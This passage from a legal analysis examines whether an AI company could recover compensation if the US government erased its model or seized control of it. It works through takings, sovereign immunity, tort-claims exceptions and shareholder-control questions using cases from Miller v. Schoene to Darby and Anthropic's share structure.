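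*Miller* is in some ways a worse precedent than *Caltex* for an AI company seeking compensation, because no army was approaching and the cedars were ordinary, lawful trees whose owners had done nothing wrong.

### Houses wrecked by the police

In June 2015 an armed shoplifting suspect hid from the police in a house in Greenwood Village, Colorado, where John Lech lived with his girlfriend and her son. While getting him out, the police damaged the house so badly that the family had to rebuild it from the ground up. Courthouse News reported that the city offered $5,000 and denied liability. According to Reason's *Militarization of Police*, the insurer paid $345,000 on a house appraised at $580,000, and Lech borrowed $390,000 to rebuild.

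The Tenth Circuit held in *Lech v. Jackson* (2019) that the city owed the family nothing. The judges distinguished eminent domain, the power to acquire property for public use, from the police power, a government's general authority to protect health and safety. They held that officers chasing a suspect use the police power, so the Takings Clause did not apply. The order isn't binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2020.

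The next case had more sympathetic facts. In July 2020 a fugitive who had kidnapped a fifteen-year-old girl hid in a house in McKinney, Texas, that Vicki Baker was about to sell. He released the girl but refused to come out. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors, and drove a tank-like vehicle through the fence. They found he had killed himself. The damage came to about $50,000, Baker's insurer refused to cover it, and a jury awarded her nearly $60,000. Everyone agreed the police had acted properly.

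The Fifth Circuit threw out her award under the federal Constitution, but on narrower grounds than in *Lech*. It held that the government owes nothing when officers had to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people, but it would not accept that the police power always excuses payment.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. In a statement in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, which Justice Gorsuch joined, Justice Sotomayor (2024) called the question serious and unresolved. She observed that the city would plainly have had to pay if it had razed the house to build a park. She suggested that the older cases might cover only property that would have been lost anyway, such as a building in the path of a fire or a depot about to fall to an invader. Destroying Baker's house was necessary, but the house would not otherwise have been lost. *Bowditch*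 fits this reading less well than *Caltex*, since the building was not yet burning, but the reading gives owners their best argument for a narrow necessity doctrine.

Sotomayor also described a disagreement among the appeals courts. The Fourth Circuit has held that the police power does not automatically defeat a claim, while the Seventh and Federal Circuits have held that the Takings Clause doesn't apply to property damaged or retained under a power other than eminent domain. The takings blog post *Cert Denied (With Hints) In SWAT Takings Case* (2024) points out that the courts differ in their reasoning, but the owners keep losing.

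In 2025, however, a federal district judge held that the city owed Baker the jury's award under the Texas Constitution, which requires payment for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use. The Texas Supreme Court had sided with the owners in a similar dispute in 1980, after Houston police set fire to a house to drive out escaped convicts. The Seventh Circuit, following its existing precedent, rejected a federal claim in 2025 by Amy Hadley of South Bend, Indiana, whose house police had damaged in a search for a fugitive who wasn't there.

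The Texas ruling is little help against the federal government, which is bound only by the Fifth Amendment, and that amendment refers only to property "taken." The Federal Circuit's position on the police power comes from *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), in which prosecutors seized an innocent wholesaler's drugs as evidence and held them until they expired, and the wholesaler recovered nothing. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *TrinCo*, where the same court required the government to prove an emergency. Lawyers defending an erasure order would cite *AmeriSource* first and argue that the president was protecting public safety, not acquiring property. The company would reply that if this were enough, the court in *TrinCo* would have had no reason to ask how close the fire was.

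### Britain pays, then changes its mind

British forces blew up the Burmah Oil group's installations in Burma in 1942 before the Japanese arrived, as American forces had done to oil facilities in Manila. The group sued, and in 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in its favor by three votes to two. The majority in *Burmah Oil Co. v. Lord Advocate* held that the Crown could lawfully destroy the installations in wartime without an act of Parliament, but had to pay for them. The Crown did not have to pay for damage done in the course of battle, but that exception did not cover property demolished in advance to deny it to the enemy. The ruling is close to Vattel's rule and the opposite of the result in *Caltex*.

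The company never collected on the judgment. The government had warned the company before the trial that it would legislate if the claim succeeded, and Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965. The act abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. It applied to past as well as future acts, and it directed the courts to dismiss claims already under way.

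Congress could not do the same to an owner with a good claim under the Fifth Amendment, though it could try to close the courts to such claims, as it did during the Civil War. Congress seldom needs to do this after *Caltex*. It can also vote money for an owner who has no legal right to it, as it tried to do for Best.

### Four versions of the erasure example

Whether the company in the erasure example gets any money depends heavily on the reason for the order.

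Suppose the government erased a model because its testers had shown that the model could plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks with little human help. The government would cite *Miller v. Schoene*, and it would probably win. Even the dissent in *Caltex* might not help the company, since Justice Douglas distinguished the terminals from a public nuisance. The company's best reply is that the cedars in *Miller* spread fungus just by standing there, while a file on a disconnected disk does no harm. It could argue that the danger comes from running the model, which the government could have prevented by shutting down access or sealing one copy away. If a judge agreed, the order would fail *TrinCo*'s requirement that the response be actually necessary. But *TrinCo* concerns an emergency defense, and Virginia didn't have to prove an emergency to fell the cedars.

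The Federal Trade Commission's model-deletion orders also provide no compensation, for simpler reasons. A company has no right to keep a model it built by breaking the law, and a company that signs a settlement has consented. After Everalbum, the commission reached similar settlements over personal data with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and Rite Aid in 2023. In the erasure example the company has broken no law, so the government could not cite these orders as precedent for refusing to pay.

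Suppose the government erases a model's weights because intruders working for a hostile state are inside the company's network and have started copying them. The government would cite *Caltex*, but the oil companies in that case were about to lose their terminals whatever the army did, while a company whose weights are copied still has the original. Under Sotomayor's distinction, the company's loss was therefore not inevitable. The government could answer that a stolen model loses much of its value once foreign competitors can run it, which is partly true and would at least reduce the compensation. It would also have to explain why nobody could unplug the servers instead, an option the army did not have with the terminals. Without a war, there may be no "enemy" in the sense used in *Caltex* and *Pacific Railroad*, though a court might extend those cases to a serious enough threat.

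**Erased by mistake.** In the original example, investigators conclude a month later that the model had no part in the cyberattack. The emergency was real, since hospitals had shut down. The dispute would be over whether a judge should assess necessity with hindsight or based on what officials knew that day. According to Midpage's summary, the government argued for the second standard in the *TrinCo* litigation. *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) also favors that standard, since the Court said that an officer who reasonably relies on false information is not a trespasser. But that suit was against the officer personally, and it doesn't follow that the owner should bear the cost of the officer's mistake. In *Russell*, the Court paired the officer's protection with the government's duty to pay.

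The company could therefore concede that the president acted in good faith and still argue that the public should pay for his error. No court appears to have settled this question for a domestic owner. This argument is the strongest form of the company's claim, and it would be more likely to succeed if officials had issued the order on a guess, without checking the access logs.

If the order lets the company keep its weights on a disk but forbids anyone to run them, the company would probably receive less compensation than if the government had erased them by mistake, even though the order seems less harsh. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper mines. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mines' owners nothing, because it had neither occupied the mines nor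 used them. The government did have to pay in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), where it had taken possession of a coal mine.

A company in this position would have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors. It could point to its total loss of income and, if the order had no end date, to the length of the ban. The government would respond that the company still had its model. The model might not be worth much by then, since one that is a year or two behind its competitors can be as hard to sell as the wholesaler's expired drugs.

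## Sovereign immunity and acts without legal authority

The cases on seized and destroyed property mostly concerned orders that the government had legal power to give, and that power is doubtful in both invented cases. An illegal order can make a claim for money harder to win, because the United States pays only where it has agreed to pay, and courts have often held that it never agreed to pay for acts that Congress did not authorize.

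### Why the government needs to consent

English courts heard claims against the king only with his consent. American judges kept the rule after the Revolution, although there was no longer a king and the Constitution doesn't mention it. Alexander Hamilton defended it in *The Federalist* as part of what it means to be sovereign. In 1907, Justice Holmes argued that nobody can hold a legal right against the authority that makes the law on which the right depends. That argument fits the British Parliament better than Congress, which cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment on its own.

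The practical reasons are stronger. Congress controls federal spending, and a judge who awards money without its consent bypasses that control. Officials also need to be able to act before a dispute is resolved. Chief Justice Vinson, who later wrote the opinion on the Manila oil terminals, relied on this second reason in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). He reasoned that, unless the Constitution is at stake, the government's need to work without direct interference from judges outweighs the disadvantage to a citizen who has to claim money afterward.

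### Orders against officials

Courts found a way around sovereign immunity when Congress had still consented to few suits against the United States. In 1864 the government acquired Arlington, the Virginia estate of Robert E. Lee's wife, at a sale for $92.07 in unpaid tax, which its commissioners had refused to accept from anyone but the owner in person. The army put a fort and a cemetery on the land. After the war Lee's son sued the officers in charge, and in *United States v. Lee* (1882) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he could recover the estate. If the tax sale was invalid, the officers had no lawful power to hold the land, so a suit against them was not a suit against the United States. Congress then bought the estate from him for $150,000.

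*Larson* limited that idea. A company claimed that the War Assets Administration had sold it surplus coal and then resold the coal to someone else, and asked for an order stopping the second sale. Vinson held that a judge may give such an order only if the official exceeded the powers granted by statute, or if those powers or their use were unconstitutional. An official who merely misreads a contract is still acting for the government, even if the mistake is a tort. Vinson also read *Lee* more narrowly than its language suggested. In 1882 the Lee family had no court in which to claim compensation, so keeping the land without paying was unconstitutional. An owner who can claim compensation today can't make the same argument. In *Malone v. Bowdoin*, the Court applied *Larson* to land held by a federal officer, and the people who said they owned it lost.

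An owner can therefore ask for the property back if they can show that the government's seizure exceeded a statute, but can ask only for money if the seizure was lawful.

In 1976 Congress simplified the first kind of suit by amending the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act. The amendment consented to suits for relief "other than money damages", so a company can now sue the agency by name without relying on the legal fiction that the secretary of defense acted as a private person. Congress kept an exception for military authority exercised in the field in time of war. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the act, so the company has to challenge the officials who carry out his order.

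The distinction between an order and an award of money became less clear in 2025, when the new administration canceled thousands of research and training grants. A judge in Boston ordered the Department of Education to keep paying for teacher training. The Supreme Court suspended his order that April in *Department of Education v. California*, by five votes to four. The majority thought that the Administrative Procedure Act probably does not let a judge enforce a contract to pay money, and that such claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

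In August the Court split a similar case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, over medical research grants worth about $783 million. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on both parts. Researchers could challenge the agency's policy guidance in federal district court, but had to bring claims over the canceled grants in the Court of Federal Claims. Both rulings were temporary orders, though lower courts have had to follow them.

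If an agency cancels an AI company's federal contracts to put pressure on the company, the Court of Federal Claims can award it money but, with a few exceptions, can't order the agency to restore the contracts.

### Tort claims and their exceptions

The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for its employees' wrongs roughly as a private employer would be under the law of the state where the wrongs happened. The claimant must first write to the agency within two years, naming a sum, and wait up to six months for an answer. A federal judge then hears the case without a jury. The claimant usually can't recover more than the sum named, and the Act doesn't allow punitive damages.

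The Federal Tort Claims Act lets owners sue the United States when officials wrongly destroy their property, but its exceptions bar many such claims. The broadest exception covers "discretionary functions", even when the official abused the discretion. The Supreme Court first interpreted it in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), which arose from a 1947 explosion in the harbor at Texas City. A cargo of fertilizer from a government program had blown up and killed more than 500 people. The Court ruled four to three against the victims' families because the government had made its decisions about the fertilizer at the planning level. Two years later Congress voted to pay claims anyway, which came to about $17 million.

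Later cases turned the exception into a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the official had any choice, since an employee has no discretion to ignore a specific instruction in a statute or regulation. If there was a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that rests on social, economic or political policy. A presidential order to erase a dangerous AI model easily passes both steps. Appeals courts disagree about whether an official can have discretion to violate the Constitution, and an owner would have a better chance in a circuit that has held that officials cannot.

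The act also excludes claims against employees who take due care in carrying out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. The officials who watch the company's engineers delete the weights and the technician who checks the backups would rely on this exclusion. It might not protect them if the order rested only on the president's constitutional powers, because they would then be carrying out neither a statute nor a regulation.

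Another exception covers combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war, even if war has not been declared. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Ninth Circuit rejected the families' suit in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the naval conflict in the Persian Gulf qualified. Government lawyers could try to extend the exception to a military response to a cyberattack, but deleting a file at a company in California is very different from combat, and they would hardly need the argument.

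The exception for intentional torts probably wouldn't bar a claim for property destroyed on purpose, because that is usually the tort of conversion, which isn't on the exception's list of wrongs. But the list does include misrepresentation, deceit and interference with contract rights. A claim that officials lied about the evidence would fall under the first two, and a claim for lost customers might fall under the third. A separate exception covers property that law enforcement officers detain. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984) the Supreme Court applied it to an art collection damaged in customs custody, so if the FBI took away a company's disks and ruined them, the company would probably have no tort claim.

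In 1974 Congress restored liability for six intentional torts, including assault and false arrest, when investigative or law enforcement officers commit them. The most recent Supreme Court case on the act concerns that change. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts that federal officers with warrants for a suspected gang house raided the wrong home, damaging it and injuring the people inside. The Eleventh Circuit had held that the 1974 change also overrode the discretionary-function exception, which helped victims, but it let the government avoid liability if the officers' acts had "some nexus with furthering federal policy" and reasonably complied with federal law.

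All nine justices rejected both parts of that approach in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Court held that the 1974 change overrides only the intentional-tort exception, and that the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law, gives the United States no defense to a claim under the act. The family won another hearing, where the lower court had to decide whether choosing the wrong house was a discretionary function. The ruling helps an AI company a little because it removes a defense for anything connected to federal policy, which would have fit an emergency order well. But the discretionary-function exception remains, and it would defeat the company's claim.

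The Federal Tort Claims Act gives plaintiffs a better chance when an official breaks a clear rule. The Food and Drug Administration posted a drug company's manufacturing secrets for a thyroid medicine on its website. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit let the company's tort suit go forward because the law forbade the disclosure and left the agency no discretion. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. If an agency's staff carelessly put a copied model's weights on a public server, the lab would have a serious tort claim. The claim would be weaker if a contractor did it, because the Tort Claims Act doesn't cover independent contractors.

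### The rule that a taking must be authorized

An owner who can't use the tort act will want to argue that the order was a taking. Under a long line of cases, the government owes compensation only if the official had authority to take the property.

The rule's best-known source is *Hooe v. United States* (1910). A federal agency rented a building in Washington, except for the basement, for $4,000 a year, but occupied the basement anyway. The owners asked for $6,000. Congress voted $4,500 and specified that this was full payment for the building. The agency kept using the basement, and the owners sued for the difference. The Supreme Court held that they could recover nothing more, because an official who acts without the authority of Congress can't create a claim against the government.

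In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general took possession of a company's property under a statute that gave that power to the secretary of war. The secretary later approved the seizure, but the Court held that the government owed nothing for the general's actions before the approval. Who signs an emergency order to an AI company, and when, could therefore affect the company's compensation.

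The rule protects Congress's control over spending. If any official could commit the United States to pay by seizing something, a general could in effect spend money that Congress had refused him. But it also means that an owner can prove in one court that a seizure was illegal, and the government can then cite that ruling in another court as its reason for not paying. When the Supreme Court struck down the president's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, it noted that *Hooe* and the case about the general "cast doubt" on whether the companies could have claimed compensation.

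### Landlords and the eviction moratorium

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants for not paying rent, to slow the spread of COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 public health statute. The tenants still owed the rent, but many never paid it. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the moratorium take effect, because the landlords in that case were "virtually certain" to show that the agency had exceeded its powers.

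Another group of landlords had sued for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The government, which had spent months defending the moratorium as lawful, argued that it owed nothing because the moratorium was unlawful. In 2022 the judge agreed and dismissed the suit.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Prost wrote that an act is "authorized" in takings law if it is fairly chargeable to the government, even if it was unlawful. Officials who act within the normal scope of their duties, for instance by carrying out a statute in good faith, usually bind the government even if a court later finds that they misread the statute. They don't bind the government if the act was outside their normal duties, or if Congress had explicitly forbidden the act or otherwise made its opposition clear.

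Judge Prost based the distinction on older decisions. In *Great Falls Manufacturing Co. v. Garland* (1888), Congress had let the secretary of war take the land inside a survey for a dam, and the owner said the secretary had also taken land outside it. The Supreme Court held that the government would have to pay for any such land too. In *NBH Land Co. v. United States* (1978), by contrast, Congress had twice refused to let the military expand a base, so no expansion could count as authorized.

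The court found the CDC's order sufficiently authorized to support the landlords' takings claim. Preventing disease is the agency's job, several judges had accepted its reading of the statute, and Congress had extended the moratorium for a month. Congress had also approved $46.55 billion in emergency rental assistance, which was ultimately meant for landlords. The court then held that forcing owners to keep tenants they had a right to remove could amount to a physical taking, a kind that almost always requires compensation.

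Judge Dyk, who dissented, wanted a plain rule that an act exceeding statutory authority is unauthorized. When the full court refused to rehear the case, in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), he cited eight Supreme Court opinions from 1903 to 1974 in support. He also argued that the majority had brought a tort standard into takings law, creating a way around the discretionary-function exception, which would plainly have barred the landlords from suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act. He feared that agencies would give up legitimate programs to avoid paying compensation.

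The old cases don't settle the matter. Judge Prost could explain most of them by an explicit limit Congress had set, but several use broader language. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court wrote that taking property "without authorization of Congress" gives the citizen no right of recovery. Judge Chen, who voted against a rehearing, thought the majority was right but found Dyk's reading reasonable, and he asked the Supreme Court to decide.

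Dyk's history is less convincing. He cites *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which the king's messengers were personally liable for searching a man's house and taking his belongings without a valid warrant. He argues that at the time of the Fifth Amendment, the remedy for an unauthorized seizure was a suit against the officer. But as he acknowledges, Congress made federal employees personally immune in 1988 from ordinary tort claims for acts within the scope of their work. An owner who loses a takings claim because the act was a mere tort now faces both the officer's immunity and the exception in the tort act. Dyk's point about the exception is also weaker, because Congress can limit a consent to be sued that it gave by statute, but the duty to compensate for a taking comes from the Constitution.

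According to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for the landlords' trade association, the government twice got more time to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, then let the final deadline of November 3, 2025 pass. The suit went back for the two sides to work out compensation.

By May 2026 more than 1,500 owners had joined the lawsuit and hoped for as much as $1.5 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses* (2026). Their complaint put the whole industry's losses at $57 billion. By September there were about 2,600 owners and talk of a settlement near $1 billion, according to CRE Daily's *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600*. Most landlords never sued, so the $1 billion and the $57 billion cover different groups, but the gap still suggests that late compensation may leave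 much of the loss uncovered. One of the landlords' lawyers told Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, that the sides were still arguing over which months of lost rent to count, because crowded courts had delayed evictions long after the moratorium ended.

The ruling did not help everyone. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar suit over eviction bans that Washington State and its cities had imposed, because appeals courts do not generally treat landlord-tenant rules as physical takings (Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*).

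*Darby* now binds the Court of Federal Claims and later panels of the Federal Circuit, but the Supreme Court has never approved it. The government would have strong reason to challenge it again if more money were at stake than in the landlords' settlement, as could easily happen with a claim over a frontier AI model.

### Getting back what the government obtained illegally

An illegal exaction claim, which seeks the return of what the government obtained by breaking a law, can succeed even if the government's act was unauthorized. Taxpayers and importers usually bring these claims. Companies that paid emergency tariffs before the Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs in 2026 had claims of this general kind, though Congress sends tariff refund cases to a separate trade court.

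An owner can sometimes recover money that it did not pay directly to the government. In the 1990s the immigration service made airlines house and guard passengers who had asked for asylum, although the law required the government to bear that cost. The Federal Circuit held in *Aerolineas Argentinas v. United States* (1996) that the airlines could recover what they had spent, because they had in effect paid the government's bill. An AI company that an agency unlawfully compelled to run a model for it without payment could use that ruling to claim the cost of the electricity and the chips.

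However, the doctrine returns only what the government gained, and an owner may have lost far more. Judges have also applied it mainly to money, so a claim for other property, such as shares or a file, is less certain. The shareholders of the insurer AIG argued that the government had illegally exacted control of the company in 2008, but they received no payment. The landlords in *Darby* pleaded illegal exaction as an alternative, and the Federal Circuit did not decide that claim because they had won on their other one.

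### The two examples, lawful and unlawful

If a court decides that the DPA allowed the president to order the model's erasure, the company meets the authority requirement, and its claim for compensation depends on the arguments about public necessity and dangerous property. Its tort claim fails because the president made a policy choice and his officials carefully carried out a valid statute.

If the order was illegal, the company has no takings claim under Judge Dyk's rule. Under *Darby* it has one if the officials read the DPA in good faith and Congress had not forbidden what they did. The government would point out that Congress let the president's requisition power lapse in 1953, which looks a little like the two refusals in *NBH*. But Congress let the power lapse without voting on anything like an erasure order, and the allocation power is worded very broadly, so the company would have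 the stronger argument. Its claim would be weaker if the DPA argument failed and only the president's constitutional powers remained, because the officials would then have had no act of Congress to carry out in good faith. *Russell* helps the company a little here, because the Court found a duty to pay even though the officers had relied on wartime necessity.

Under this test, the owner's claim for compensation oddly gets weaker as the abuse gets worse. The government must pay when an official makes an honest legal mistake, but probably not when the official knows that Congress has forbidden the act. The tort act partly makes up for this. An official has no discretion to disobey a specific prohibition, so the fact that defeats the takings claim may allow the tort claim to proceed. Under Dyk's rule, an order that was illegal only because officials stretched a vague statute would give the company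 neither claim.

The company might therefore want to bring both claims. But under section 1500 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while another suit on the same facts is pending elsewhere, and the tort claim belongs in a federal district court. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the bar even though the two suits asked for different relief. A company that asks a district court for an emergency order on the first day can therefore block its own claim for compensation until that suit is over. Lawyers avoid this by filing in the Court of Federal Claims first, which is easy to forget when there are only 24 hours to act.

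In the control example, a lawful order leaves the owners fairly well placed, since section 18 requires fair and just compensation and the dispute is only over the amount. If the order was unlawful, the owners can ask for the company back, an option the owners of an erased model don't have. The closest precedent is *Land v. Dollar*, a 1947 Supreme Court case over shares in a steamship line. According to LexPlug's summary, the former owners said they had only pledged the shares to a federal commission, which refused to return them, and the Court let them sue the officials for exceeding their powers. They eventually won, but officials still resisted handing over the shares. In 1952 the two sides agreed to sell them and split the proceeds.

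The owners would still want money for what the three administrators did in the meantime. *Great Falls* supports their claim over the seizure of the data centers, and perhaps over the suspension of the directors, if a court sees the suspension as overstepping a power that Congress did grant. Giving the training methods to a defense contractor is harder to describe as running a facility. The government could also use a defect in its own order as a defense. Section 18 applies only after a company refuses a proper order for goods, and in *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1978) the Court of Claims treated a seizure power as unavailable because the emergency required by the statute did not exist.

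### Firms that obey an order

A company that erases its model may face claims from its customers. Section 707 of the DPA protects it against most of them, since it covers anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order under the act. The company should therefore insist on a written order that cites the DPA. If the order cites only the president's constitutional powers, section 707 doesn't apply, and the company has to rely on any terms in its contracts about government action.

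Even informal government pressure can excuse a company for breaking a contract. During the Vietnam War, officials pressed aircraft makers to put military work first, often without written orders, and McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. The Fifth Circuit set the award aside in 1976 and allowed the manufacturer to rely on informal as well as formal government requests to excuse the delays. An AI company that gave in to a threat, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do in February 2026, would cite that ruling against its customers, although other appeals courts might not follow it.

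Section 707 gives a firm a defense against liability but no right to reimbursement. The makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam, produced it under DPA orders. They paid veterans $180 million to settle a lawsuit, and two of them then asked the government to reimburse their share. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to two, observing that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". An AI company that settled with its customers would likewise be unable to recover the settlement under section 707.

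Contractors who help the government are in a different position. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor building river works for the government was not liable for washing away a farmer's land, because Congress had authorized the work. Contractors lose that protection if the authority was invalid. In the control example, the company could bring a trade-secret suit against the defense contractor that received the weights, and sovereign immunity wouldn't block the suit because the United States would not be the defendant. For an owner who can prove that the order was illegal, such a suit may be worth more than a claim against the government.

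### When the evidence is secret

Any of these claims can fail because the government will not disclose the facts. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build a stealth attack plane, the A-12. The work ran late and over budget, and in 1991 the Navy canceled the contract and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies claimed more than $1.2 billion and said the Navy had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth. Courts could not decide whether that was true without exposing military secrets.

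In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a contract case, the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when they went to court, and neither got any money. The Court reasoned unanimously that defense contractors know the risk of secrecy when they sign. An AI company that never agreed to that risk has a good argument that this reasoning doesn't apply to it. But if a court still left both sides where they were, the owner would bear the loss, because its property would already have been erased.

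In other kinds of cases, courts usually exclude the secret evidence and continue the case. Some have dismissed the suit when the missing evidence would have given the government a valid defense. In the erasure example, the government's best defense is that it had intelligence linking the model to the attacks on the hospitals. If the agencies refuse to produce it, the company's case might get stronger, because the government has to prove the emergency, or the judge might dismiss it. The judge would have a lot of freedom in choosing whether to dismiss the case or let it continue.

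### Consent that came late

Congress can always consent to claims after the event. The largest wartime example in the United States concerned Japanese Americans, whom the army removed from the West Coast in 1942. About 120,000 people, most of them citizens, were sent to camps. Families had days or weeks to sell farms, shops, cars and fishing boats, and many sold for a small fraction of the value or lost what they left in storage.

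In 1948 Congress passed the Japanese American Evacuation Claims Act, which let Japanese Americans claim for property lost as a "reasonable and natural consequence" of their removal. The act did not cover lost wages, lost profits or the years spent in the camps. Claimants had to prove their losses with records that many of them had been forced to abandon. The Justice Department examined the first claims so slowly that in 1951 Congress let it settle small ones without a full examination, for up to the lesser of $2,500 or three quarters of the claim. People filed about 26,500 claims for $148 million. The government paid about $37 million, a quarter of the amount claimed, without interest, and finished the last claim in 1965.

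In *Hohri v. United States*, filed in 1983, William Hohri and other former Japanese American internees sued for about $27 billion on behalf of everyone the army had removed. The trial judge dismissed most of the case because of sovereign immunity, and dismissed the claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment because the six-year filing deadline had passed long before. The plaintiffs argued that the deadline should not bar them because the government had hidden wartime intelligence that undercut the army's justification of military necessity. The judge found that enough of that intelligence had been public since the late 1940s for them to have sued in time.

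The D.C. Circuit revived the compensation claim in 1986, reasoning that nobody could have overcome the courts' deference to the army until Congress questioned the removal by setting up a commission in 1980. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that the appeal should have gone to the Federal Circuit, which sided with the trial judge in 1988.

In August 1988 President Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act, which apologized for the removal and promised $20,000 to each surviving internee. The Act resulted from the commission's report and years of campaigning by former internees, after the lawsuit had failed. Internees who accepted the money gave up any remaining claim against the United States. Payments began in October 1990, 48 years after the removal, and totaled about $1.6 billion for 82,219 people. Everyone got the same sum, regardless of how much their family had lost. Internees who had died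 before the signing got nothing, and neither did their heirs.

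## Compensation when control of a company changes hands

Shareholders in the control example have lost half the value of their shares and all influence over the company, but they still own the shares. Russell could show that the government had taken his steamboats, whereas a shareholder must first explain what the government took and whether it took it from the shareholders, the company, or whoever controlled the votes. Whether anyone is compensated often depends on the answer.

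The government can gain control of a company by seizing all of its shares, a bare majority, or only those that carry the deciding votes. It can also leave the shares alone and install its own managers, as in the control example. Seizing every share costs the most because the government has to pay for the whole company.

### A majority for half the price

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. If the government seized all of them, it would owe about $200 million. If it seized 51 percent, it would owe $102 million and could still hire and fire the directors and executives. The other shareholders would hold a minority stake in a company the government ran. Porcaro thinks they would have a fairly good claim to compensation if the government shut the company down, and a weaker one if it ran the business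 much as before.

Porcaro's figures use the ordinary market price, which favors the government because buyers who want control of a company usually pay more. He expects shareholders to ask for this premium.

The minority's claim may also depend on how the government chooses its 51 million shares. When the government takes part of a farm, it normally has to pay for that land and for any damage to the rest of the owner's farm. If it took 51 of every 100 shares from each holder and the remaining shares then fell to $1, each holder could argue by analogy that the government owed them for the loss in value. If it instead took all the shares of a few large holders, it would have taken nothing directly from the small ones. They would resemble Omnia, the steel buyer whose contract became worthless when the government requisitioned the mill's output.

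No current statute plainly lets the president seize stock in an American-owned company. Porcaro expects shareholders to cite the 1952 steel case and argue that the president needs approval from Congress. If the president seized the stock anyway and no court stopped him, shareholders would have to show under *Darby* that the seizure was attributable to the government. This is hardest to show when officials relied only on the president's constitutional powers.

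### The two shares that control Anthropic

At many technology companies, most of the money at stake belongs to people who don't control the votes. Porcaro gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock and controls 61 percent of its votes. Anthropic goes further, with two shares that carry only control.

Anthropic's Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders hold it through Founder LLC and vote among themselves on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither share has economic rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI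 Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from Anthropic's registration statement, so holding one would bring no dividend and no part of the price if someone bought the company.

Porcaro asks what the government would have to pay if it seized only those two shares. He thinks it would owe something, since control of Anthropic has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company then hoped to list. Anthropic's publicly traded shares closed their first day of trading on November 19 at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

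The government's best argument for a low price is that a court would ask what a willing buyer would pay, and nobody would pay much for a share that never yields any money. The holders would answer that the votes decide what happens to $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and one of the world's best AI models. But a private buyer couldn't lawfully take that cash for itself. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions reduce what a buyer would offer, and so perhaps what the government would owe.

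The government might try to save more money by taking only the Class T share, which already elects a majority of the board, but that could fail. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A government that wanted lasting control would therefore have reason to take the founders' share too.

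Public shareholders would have the largest losses and, in Porcaro's view, a surprisingly weak claim. They bought into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put a stated purpose ahead of profit, and Anthropic warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. This is a fair point about what investors could reasonably expect, which is one of the *Penn Central* factors. But accepting that the trust might delay a product for safety does not obviously mean accepting that an agency might give the weights to a defense contractor.

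The founders are in a better position than other shareholders because they also hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, worth about $165 billion at the first day's close. They could argue that the government had taken the controlling part of their property and damaged the rest, like the farmer who loses a strip of land. The government would reply that Founder LLC, not the founders, owned the Class F share. The trust could not make the founders' argument because it owns no ordinary shares. No court has decided a case like this.

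### The rescue of AIG

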